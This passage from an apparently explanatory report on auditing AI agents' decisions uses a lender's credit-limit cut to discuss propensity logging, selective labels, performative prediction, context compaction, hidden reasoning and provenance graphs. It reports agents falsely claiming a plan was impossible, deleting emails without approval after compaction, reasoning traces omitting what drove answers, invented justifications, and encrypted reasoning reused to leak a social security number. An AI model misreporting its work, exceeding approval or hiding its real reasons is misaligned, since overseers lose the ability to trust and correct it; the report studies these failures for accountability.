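The reviewer can now look up what the database contained at 09:14 on 3 March and find the missed payment, which gave the agent a reason to act. The reviewer can also look up what the lender now believes about February and see that the reason was false. Both answers matter to the customer, who may be owed a higher limit even though the agent followed the rules.

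A two-time database shows what the lender had on file, which is not always what the agent read. The agent may have received an out-of-date copy, or its request may have failed. The saved tool response is better evidence of what reached the agent, while the database is better for tracing the source of that information and checking whether it was right.

### How propensities help to compare actions

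If the log records inputs and actions accurately, the lender can use it to study whether a different rule would have worked better. Raw success rates are a poor guide, because systems choose different actions for different people. If an agent mostly offers payment plans to customers in financial trouble, many customers with payment plans will default even if the plans help.

Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the data-collecting policy rarely took. The estimated average reward of a new rule π is

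V(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} rₜ / pₜ

where N is the number of decisions, and xₜ, aₜ, rₜ and pₜ are the context, action, reward and propensity of decision t. The term 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} is 1 if the new rule would have taken the logged action and 0 if it would have taken another. An action with a propensity of one in five therefore counts five times, to stand in for the four similar cases in which the system did something else.

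Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, choosing action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2. A succeeds 10 percent of the time and B succeeds 20 percent of the time. On average, the log will contain 800 uses of A with 80 successes, and 200 uses of B with 40 successes. The formula recovers the true rates:

- Always choosing A: (80 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 1,000 = 10 percent
- Always choosing B: (40 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 20 percent

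Now suppose that a later business rule changes half of the B choices into A, at random. The log keeps the final action, but with the probability of the original choice. There are still 800 uses of A with a propensity of 0.8 and 80 successes. There are also 100 converted cases, which the log lists as A with a propensity of 0.2. These customers received A, so about 10 of them succeed. The remaining 100 uses of B bring 20 successes. The estimates become:

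- Always choosing A: (80 ÷ 0.8 + 10 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 15 percent
- Always choosing B: (20 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 10 percent

A now looks better than B, although B is twice as good. Every entry in the log is accurate on its own, because the customer did receive A and the system did make its choice with a probability of 0.2. The error comes from combining the action the customer received with the probability of the system's choice. Each converted success counts five times, as if A were a rare action, and half of B's successes are missing from its total.

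The lender could avoid this by logging both the system's choice and the final action. If it knows that the rule converts half of the B choices at random, it can calculate that customers received A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The formula then gives 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B again (90 ÷ 0.9 and 20 ÷ 0.1, each divided by 1,000). The lender could also use the original choices and propensities to estimate the result when the system chooses B and the business rule stays in place. This gives 15 percent ((20 + 10) ÷ 0.2 ÷ 1,000), the correct figure for a mixture of half B and half A. If the lender logs only the final action, it can't separate the result of the system choosing B from the result of the customer receiving B.

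With good propensities, old records can be used to evaluate rules that didn't exist when the system collected the data. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the data needed for 21 ordinary A/B tests, which compare rules by running each on a random share of users, could instead be used to evaluate a billion rules.

### What propensities cannot repair

The method gives imprecise estimates for actions the system rarely took. In the example, the estimate for B has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the system had chosen B only 1 percent of the time, the log would contain about ten uses of B and two successes, each counting a hundred times. The standard error would be about 14 points, which is too large to distinguish a 20 percent success rate from a 10 percent one.

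If the system never takes an action, that action's propensity is zero and the log contains no cases to reweight. This is a serious limitation for the credit agent, whose policy calls for the lowest permitted limit, so it always chooses $2,500 for a customer in this position. A deterministic system like this gives its chosen action a propensity of 1 and every alternative a propensity of 0. However many of these decisions the lender logs, and in whatever detail, the log won't show how customers would have fared at $5,000. The small variations between identical runs of a language model don't solve this, because nobody knows how probable each variation was.

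Propensities also can't correct a wrong input or keep old evidence up to date. Agarwal and colleagues trained a rule on one day of MSN data. The next day, it got 73 percent as many clicks as a rule trained on that day's data, and the day after, it got 46 percent as many. News changes faster than borrowing, but a rule that worked for last year's borrowers may also fail in a recession. The formula estimates an average over many people, so it doesn't show why the agent cut this customer's limit or what this customer would have done otherwise.

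### Outcomes that a refusal hides

Acting on a decision can make it impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. For example, a lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have returned for trial.

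D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. The company's data came from the decisions of human loan officers, so it showed whether a borrower had defaulted only if an officer had approved the loan. The company could therefore test whether refusing some of the approved borrowers would reduce its losses, but not whether it could safely lend to people the officers had refused.

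Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for the model's default rate. Suppose the officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would have approved 700, including 550 of the officers' 600. Of those 550 borrowers, 50 defaulted. The officers refused the other 150, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model's default rate could be anywhere from about 7 percent (50 ÷ 700), if all 150 had repaid, to about 29 percent (200 ÷ 700), if all had defaulted. D'Amour's article explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range with a randomised trial of two human-led processes, for example with and without AI advice. Each process approves some people whom the other would refuse, so the lender observes more of the missing outcomes.

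Human decisions add another problem, because officers may use information they don't write down, such as the impression an applicant made in person. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such cases the data may again support only a range of answers. To get a single answer, the analyst has to assume that the recorded information accounts for who was selected, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of either decision. Better records make the first assumption more believable, but a lender can meet the second only by approving some people it would normally refuse.

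*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about credit scorecards. A lender that changes its scorecard from time to time can still explain who received loans if it has documented every change and knows the full approval policy. Manual overrides can make this impossible. For example, staff may reject an applicant who has a County Court Judgment (a British court's order to pay a debt), even though the scorecard doesn't use such judgments and recommends approval. Unless somebody records the reason, a later analyst will see two applicants with the same score and different decisions, and won't know why.

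The researchers also simulated how wrong a lender can be about its own scorecard. The lender scored a stream of applicants, approved those who seemed safest, observed which of them repaid, retrained the scorecard on the approved customers, and started again. Because the applicants were synthetic, the researchers knew whether the rejected ones would have repaid. They repeated the simulation 100 times. When they tested the scorecard on previously approved customers, about 1.4 percent of the people it would accept were bad risks. On a representative sample of new applicants, the figure was about 21 percent.

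Most lenders should expect a smaller gap, because the simulation assumed that only 30 percent of applicants were good risks. Kozodoi and colleagues also had data from a real online lender that had approved some loans at random. Estimates based only on accepted customers missed the true rate of bad loans by about 3.6 percentage points. Weighting the records, as propensity methods do, reduced the error only slightly, to 3.2 points. A method that combined weights with predicted outcomes increased it to 11.7 points. The most accurate method used rejected applicants' existing risk scores to fill in their probable outcomes, which reduced the error to 1.3 points. The researchers could measure these errors only because the lender had approved some loans at random.

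Granting loans to learn outcomes that would otherwise be missing is expensive. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports on 1,967 loans that the German company Kreditech granted without any scoring. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as customers whom the company had accepted in the normal way. A lender can limit the cost by choosing which missing outcomes to pay for. *Hidden Tails* (2026) proposes ranking them by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost.

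Doctors can't withhold treatment at random just to improve a dataset. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For the other patients, it tests models against experts' guesses about what would have happened. The paper describes these guesses as imperfect and reports results for these patients separately from results for patients whose outcomes are known.

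### Predictions that change what they predict

Even when the lender observes an outcome, its own decision may have helped to cause it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, and a default then seems to confirm the prediction. The idea is much older than machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued before his work on game theory that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it predicted. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when drivers avoid a road because they heard it would be congested.

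In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings θ tries to minimise its average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with D(θ), the population that results when people live with the model's decisions. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on the population D(θ)

which is hard to work with because changing the model also changes the data.

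In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, 70 percent of a high-risk group would default if the lender had no model. The lender charges higher interest when its model predicts more defaults, so each percentage point that the prediction rises above 50 adds 0.1 points to the actual default rate. The first model predicts 70 percent, and 72 percent default. The lender retrains the model to predict 72 percent, and 72.2 percent default. After a few more rounds, both figures settle at about 72.2 percent. They call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces doesn't change it.

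A reviewer who compares the prediction with the results would find no error. The latest data don't show that the lender's own pricing added 2.2 points to the default rate. To see this, the reviewer would need results from before the model was used, or from similar customers who paid a different rate, along with a record of which model version and interest rate applied to each customer.

A stable model isn't always the most accurate one. In this example, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 75 percent, although only 72.5 percent of the group would then default. The prediction is slightly too high, but it causes more people to default, which makes the group's outcomes easier to predict. A lender that judged its model only by prediction error would therefore choose this prediction even though it harms customers.

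Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the population doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. Their proof assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and shows that retraining on accepted applicants alone can produce a model as bad as its settings allow.

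The proof uses a population in which every applicant would repay and 10 percent have a certain feature. The model can treat the feature as a good sign or ignore it, and the best model ignores it. But if the first model even slightly favours people with the feature, it accepts them and refuses everyone else. The lender then sees only people with the feature, all of whom repay, and retraining makes the model as confident as it can be that the feature matters. It ends up giving the lowest possible scores to the other 90 percent, although they would all have repaid. A complete log of accepted loans would fit the model perfectly, because it would contain no one without the feature.

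Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The model approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50 percent, and its decisions changed applicants' credit scores for the next round. A lender that trained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the stable model than one that also allowed for the worst plausible outcomes among rejected applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as the accepted-only lender, so keeping more history isn't enough if it always leaves out the same people. The standard estimator that combines propensities with predicted outcomes failed completely, probably because decisions made with a fixed cut-off involve no randomness.

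The worst-case method requires an estimate of how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants, and a lender with a fixed cut-off can't get that from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group that the lender had accepted at random.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Doctors use clinical risk models to prevent the outcomes the models predict. If a model predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the hospital's records will show an alert followed by no deterioration, just as they would after a false alarm.

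Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this by editing the data behind a published model that uses hospital records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they marked the patient as treated with a set probability. If a patient marked this way had gone on to have the bad outcome, they deleted that outcome with another set probability, as if the treatment had worked. When they scored the model against the edited data, its measured accuracy fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions had not changed. In a further simulation, alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. This distorted the model's measured sensitivity (the share of at-risk patients it flags) by about 40 percent, and the measured share of its alerts that are correct by about 65 percent.

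Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 20 who would also deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent deterioration in 40 of the 60. The hospital then sees 20 patients deteriorate after an alert and 20 without one. It concludes that 20 percent of the alerts were correct and that the model caught half of the patients at risk, when the true figures are 60 percent and 75 percent.

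Ansari and colleagues correct the share of alerts that are right with the formula

true share = observed share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowered the rate of deterioration by 40 in 1,000, an effect of −0.04, and flagged 10 percent of patients. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60, which is the true share. In practice, the hospital doesn't know the effect and has to estimate it from how well the treatment works and from records of who received it before and after the hospital introduced the model. The method assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can test. It also assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts. A hospital could avoid these assumptions by hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients, but hiding them becomes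 hard to defend once doctors rely on them.

Retraining a model on these misleading records can make it worse. When doctors notice danger signs and act in time, a model trained on the treated patients will learn that some of those signs are fairly harmless. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use the term "naive model replacement" for a hospital swapping its old model for one trained on such data. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated the effect with 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and kept the model's sensitivity at 90 percent. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9 and 39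 percent of its specificity (its ability to recognise patients who are not at risk).

Using one model can also spoil the data for another. When the researchers trained the death model after the hospital had begun to use a different model for kidney injury, the death model's specificity fell by 8 to 15 percent. An engineer could not find the cause in the death model's logs alone. The researchers conclude that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* they recommend tracking every person affected by a prediction. This adds little to a decision record, but the record has to cover every model that influenced the patient's care.

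Acting on a model's predictions can harm people and make the model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare some patients with terminal cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict who will live for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people radiotherapy would have helped. They die even sooner, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups, and the model's predictions separate them better than before.

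van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the change in this kind of accuracy can still reveal whether a model did harm, if the reviewer also knows whether the hospital used to treat everyone or nobody, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In the radiotherapy case, the hospital had treated everyone and then stopped treating those with poor prospects. The other patients' care did not change, so the wider gap must mean that the untreated patients did worse. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, the same rise in accuracy would mean that the newly treated patients did better. The proof covers only a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a uniform earlier policy, but it identifies something that a log of the model's predictions would leave out: what the hospital did before it had the model.

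## What AI agents discard, and whether recorded reasoning can be trusted

An AI agent can lose the reasons for a decision before it acts on them. A language model remembers nothing between calls, so the scaffolding resends the task history with each call, sometimes including the model's earlier reasoning. This text must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Responses also tend to get worse as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. The scaffolding or the provider therefore removes or shortens older parts of a long history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model no longer receives what was discarded in later steps of the session.

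Suppose the lender's agent reviews several hundred accounts in one night and changes the credit limits at the end. Early on, it reads the customer's credit report and decides on a limit of $2,500 rather than $5,000. By the time it calls the tool that changes the limit, the model may no longer have access to the report, its own reasoning, or both.

### How an agent loses its earlier steps

The mildest method clears old tool results. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context editing* describes an optional feature that by default starts when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool calls and their results, and replaces older results with a placeholder. The model can then see that it requested the credit report but not what the report contained. Anthropic makes these edits on its own servers, so the lender still has the full history. But that history could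 mislead a reviewer, because it includes a report that the model could no longer see when it changed the limit. Anthropic's response includes the number of results cleared, so the lender should log that too.

Compaction goes further and replaces the history with something shorter, usually a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version in which the model summarises the conversation when it reaches a set length, and later requests leave out everything before the summary. An example in *Context editing* shrinks about 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The standard prompt in that document contains an instruction to include the model's decisions and the reasons for them. OpenAI returns the compacted history in encrypted form and does not intend people to read it, so a lender that uses it can't check whether it still includes the reason for the $2,500.

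Reasoning can disappear from a short conversation too. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 don't receive their own reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models do. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists a similar division between older and newer Claude models. Even with newer models, reasoning may be lost if the lender's software switches models partway through a task. For example, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so Opus continues the task without it.

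Some agents save notes in memory files for later sessions. With Anthropic's memory tool, Claude gets an automatic warning to save important information before old tool results are cleared. Agents or their memory software later merge and rewrite these notes, which can change their meaning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, rewriting kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. In the lender's case, "the customer reports a higher income, do not use until verified" might become "the customer has a higher income". In the tests, storing a label with each note showing how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

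The same paper reports that memory systems which only added entries performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. An append-only history therefore helps a reviewer but can hurt the agent's performance. The lender can let the agent revise its working memory, as long as a separate log keeps every old version.

Many coding agents also work in a temporary workspace that the operator deletes when the task ends, along with any notes and drafts that nobody copied elsewhere. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) preserved the project files, the agent's home directory, its temporary files and the terminal log to restart one coding session from its midpoint. Few organisations are likely to keep all of that for every task.

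### What summaries leave out

Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had erased a decision. A user had asked why text copied from a terminal program came out with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, which ran on the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to clean the text automatically during an ordinary copy and decided to use it. It stated this decision only in its reasoning, which compaction removed before the agent had written any code. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that its original approach was impossible.

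The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing only the compaction method. They also tested their own method, which keeps all the agent's visible messages word for word and lets the agent search the full record.

| Model and method | Runs in which the agent kept to its decision |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, standard summary | 13 of 35 |
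| Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers' method | 24 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, standard summary | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the researchers' method without access to old reasoning | 14 of 20 |

The standard summariser isn't given the agent's reasoning, so it had to infer the decision from everything else. In all 20 of GPT-6.1 Terra's runs with it, the summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no solution. A reviewer with only that summary would probably believe it. The comparison between methods is fairly convincing because the researchers registered their predictions in advance and the scorers did not know which method each run had used. But the researchers studied a single session that had already gone wrong once, so the figures don't show how often compaction erases decisions in general.

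Broader studies have mostly measured whether summaries preserve the user's rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. Across a larger set of tests, summaries and other compaction methods kept 17 percent of such rules on average. A separate program that extracted the rules and attached them to the summary kept more than 90 percent.

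In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a much better rate, 81 percent, in 44 real coding sessions. Part of the gap probably comes from the artificial conversations Wang and colleagues used, in which they inserted rules into long stretches of mostly unrelated text. The choice of models probably matters too, because they also tested 126 rules from real software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them.

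The 81 percent figure is an average, and results differed by type of instruction in a way that matters for accountability. Summaries lost 6 percent of instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The lender's agent would therefore be more likely to retain the task of reviewing limits than the rule against setting one below 125 percent of the balance. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that summaries lose exact numbers and exceptions first, and a credit decision often depends on both.

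Agents lose more information when they summarise their own summaries. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the prompt had asked for summaries to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

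A lender might not notice any of this from the quality of the agent's work. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction made little difference to task scores, because the goal stayed the same and the agents could reread their own files. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that coding improved after compaction, while search got worse. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that no one can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file before each summary. This did not raise the agents' scores, but it would give a reviewer both the original history and the summary that the model used afterwards.

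### What providers show of the reasoning

A lender that saves every message may still have no reasoning to save, because the main commercial providers don't release the full text.

| Models | What the customer gets by default | What the customer can request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recent models | An empty text field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning | A summary |
| OpenAI's hosted models | No readable reasoning, plus an encrypted copy if OpenAI is not storing the response | A summary |
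| Open-weight models on the customer's own machines | The full text | Nothing further |

At Anthropic, a different model writes the summaries of the agent's reasoning. The company states that they preserve the key ideas, but customers have no original to compare them with, so they couldn't tell if a summary omitted the sentence in which the agent rejected $5,000.

Claude Opus 4.6 returns a summary of its reasoning by default, but Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an empty field unless the customer asks for the summary. If the lender upgraded without requesting the summary, its agent would work as before, but new reasoning entries in its log would be blank. The lender might not notice until somebody disputed a decision.

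*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why the encrypted copy exists. Providers don't always keep a conversation on their servers, so the customer's software may have to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each request. Encryption stops the customer from reading or changing it. The blogger had a model reason about a social security number, then inserted the encrypted block into a new session on a different account, which produced the number. OpenAI now removes reasoning that comes from another organisation, and Anthropic ties the blocks of its newest models to the customer's account.

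The lender could store these blocks in case the provider agreed to decrypt them for an investigation. Unless they are decrypted, the blocks show little except roughly how much the model wrote.

With an open-weight model, the lender can save everything, but it has to save the reasoning before the software discards it. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its own open-weight model, OpenAI tells developers to drop the old reasoning from later requests once the model has given its final answer. Software that follows this advice and logs only the current conversation would lose that reasoning.

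### Asking the agent afterwards

If the log contains no reasoning, a reviewer may ask the agent why it cut the limit. The model will generate a new explanation from whatever the reviewer sends. If the reviewer sends only the account record and a question, that explanation will probably cite the 80 percent utilisation, repeating the reviewer's mistake in more confident language.

Sending an agent the complete visible conversation helps, but the agent still lacks its discarded reasoning. Woolford and Suzuki compare such an agent to an outside observer who has to infer someone's intentions from their words and actions. The inference is sometimes right. When the researchers blocked their Qwen agent's access to its old reasoning but kept its visible messages, it still followed the original plan in 40 of 70 runs. But across the experiments, in most of the runs where an agent abandoned the plan,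 it settled on the false belief that the plan could not work.

Models can also describe things that never existed. The cryptography blogger tried to extract hidden system prompts from GPT and Claude models through their programming interfaces. There were no such prompts, but the models claimed to have them and, when pushed, made up plausible ones.

A model asked later to explain a decision may give a better answer if the conversation is intact and the provider has kept the earlier reasoning available to it. Even then, the model writes a new account of its reasoning, and Anthropic's recent models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in an answer. A later explanation can suggest what to look for in the other records. It should have its own date and model version so that nobody mistakes it for part of the original decision.

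### Whether the reasoning mentions what drove the answer

A saved reasoning trace has the advantage that the model wrote it before the decision. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such traces mention what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

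Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints least often, at 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9 percent. Of the six kinds, the models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, doing so 35.5 percent of the time.

Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint.

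| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledging the hint in its reasoning, but in 92.5 percent of cases it mentioned the hint there and left it out of the answer. A lender that saved only such a model's answers would lose most of the evidence about what influenced the model.

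These percentages are approximate. For the comparison, Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", which misses paraphrases and also counts texts that mention the professor only to dismiss the advice. He also found that the method used to judge a trace can change the measured rate by as much as 30 percentage points, so the higher figures for some 2026 models don't prove that models have improved since 2025. Outside researchers can't repeat the test properly on the newest hosted models because they can't read the full reasoning.

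Models can also do useful computation that even a complete trace would not record. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests this with filler tokens, meaningless text that gives a model more room to compute before it answers. On one task, filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 61.7 to 91.7 percent, though the paper warns that selection effects may have influenced this result.

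METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has replied that traces can be informative even when they fail tests like these. Hints are unusually easy to leave out, because a model can follow "the answer is B" without writing anything. To succeed at a task that is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace and then rely on them, although the trace may still omit other influences.

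If the agent making the credit decision has to compare a long lending policy with several years of payments, its trace is probably good evidence of how it combined them. If the customer's postcode made the agent slightly more suspicious, that influence would work much like a hint, and the trace could easily omit it. The trace is therefore better evidence of how the agent arrived at $2,500 than of whether it treated the customer fairly.

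### Committing to a reason before acting

Some practitioners are more optimistic about reasoning logs. One is Seifried, chief innovation officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In *The Reasoning Revolution* (2025), he describes a colleague asking why he had created an entry in Airtable, an online database, two months earlier. Seifried did not remember it, but Airtable's log showed that the entry came from an access token he had set up for AI tools. In his saved AI conversations, he found his original request and Claude's explanation of why it had put the project in a different database from the one he had named. He argues that reasoning logs finally show why something happened, and that investigators can now read the reasons instead of reconstructing them.

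*Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* objects that the recorded reasoning may be a story the model made up to fit its answer. The article cites a 2025 study in which researchers asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a fluent justification each time. At least one justification had to be wrong, but a reader who saw only one might not have noticed.

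Seifried's case doesn't really answer this objection. The access token and his own request explained much of what happened, and neither depended on the model's account of itself. Claude's explanation was plausible, and so little was at stake that nobody needed to test it. A customer who has lost $7,500 of credit has more reason to ask for proof.

The article's remedy is to make the agent commit to a reason before it acts. The lender's software could refuse to change a limit until the agent had filled in a short form like this one, whose details are invented:

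| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Lower the limit from $10,000 to $2,500 |
| Main factor | Missed car-loan payment in February |
| Source | Credit report retrieved on 3 March |
| Rule applied | Lending policy version 7: use the lowest permitted limit |
| Alternative rejected | $5,000 |

The software would save the form, with the time and the model version, outside the agent's context, so compaction could not erase it. The agent also couldn't revise its reason after the cut had raised utilisation to 80 percent or the customer had complained. Because the entries have fixed fields, the lender could compare thousands of them and notice, for example, that one factor had become much more common after a prompt change.

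The article acknowledges that the form does not guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. The agent fills it in before acting, but may already have chosen what to do. Young cites experiments suggesting that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. The form is also part of the model's visible output, and about 67 percent of the answers in Young's comparison didn't mention the hint. Young did not require the models to list their reasons, so a direct request might work better, but it might also produce invented reasons that are tidier.

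The article also suggests recording how much weight the agent gave each factor. This would probably do more harm than good. A model that can omit an influence from its stated reasons is unlikely to report the weight of each one accurately, yet an entry like "missed payment: 70 percent" looks like a measurement.

Recent Claude models already write something similar. Before a tool call, they may add a short note on what they just found and what they will do next. These notes are a weaker record than the form because the customer receives only a summary of each and the model can skip them.

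A committed reason is most useful when it makes a specific claim that the lender can check, such as that the borrower missed a payment. If the credit report shows no missed payment, the stated reason is false. If the report shows one, the lender can rerun the case with the missed payment removed. If the agent still cuts the limit to $2,500 in most reruns, it probably had another reason that it did not write down.

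## Tracing a decision across systems and detecting altered records

To check that the borrower missed a car-loan payment, a reviewer has to trace the agent's stated reason back to the credit report, and then to the car lender that supplied the information. These records are usually in different systems, and often at different companies. Provenance links connect them, but the records are useful as evidence only if a reviewer can tell whether somebody has changed them.

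### Provenance as a graph

Provenance is easiest to picture as a graph, meaning a set of items joined by labelled links. A widely used vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of item:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
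- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a program.

The lender's AI agent is an agent in this sense, but so are the manager and the credit bureau. With some invented details, the graph of the credit-limit decision looks like this:

| Item | Type | Links to earlier items |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report of 3 March | Entity | Derived from the car lender's payment data; attributed to the credit bureau |
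| Account with a $10,000 limit and a $2,000 balance | Entity | Generated by the customer's latest purchase |
| Review at 09:14 | Activity | Used the credit report, the account, version 7 of the lending policy and a specific model version; associated with the AI agent |
| Decision to set the limit at $2,500 | Entity | Generated by the review; derived from the credit report and the policy |
| Limit change at 09:15 | Activity | Used the decision and the account with the $10,000 limit |
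| Account with a $2,500 limit and a $2,000 balance | Entity | Generated by the limit change |
| Refusal of a personal loan on 10 April | Entity | Derived from the account with the $2,500 limit |

The account appears twice because the same thing in two states can count as two entities. In W3C's example, somebody drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the trip uses the "car in Boston" and generates the "car in Cambridge". Here, the review used the account at 20 percent utilisation, and the limit change generated the account at 80 percent.

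When the credit bureau corrects its report on 20 April, the lender can also follow the links forward from the faulty report to every decision that relied on it, first the limit cut and then the loan refusal. A search for decisions that used the report would have missed the refusal, because a different system refused the loan based on the 80 percent utilisation and never read the report.

In PROV, an activity can use an entity without the result being derived from it. For example, a painting doesn't derive from a paint that the artist mixed but never applied to the canvas. This distinction is especially hard to apply to language models. Software can record automatically that the agent's review used a document, because the document was in the prompt. But derivation requires some influence, and W3C doesn't specify how to establish it. The review also used a six-week-old memory note about delaying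 a payment, and no log can show whether the note affected the outcome. The derivation links in the table therefore rest partly on the agent's own account of its reasons. PROV doesn't resolve such doubts. Two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both are valid, according to the documentation for prov, a software library based on the standard.

### Prompts and responses in the graph

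PROV is older than language-model agents and has no specific place for a prompt. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds one. It represents each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The record includes the model's name, provider and settings. It also links each tool run to the model calls that informed it. Several agent frameworks already saved prompts and responses, but kept them apart from the rest of the workflow, so a reviewer could read a response without being able to find what it had changed.

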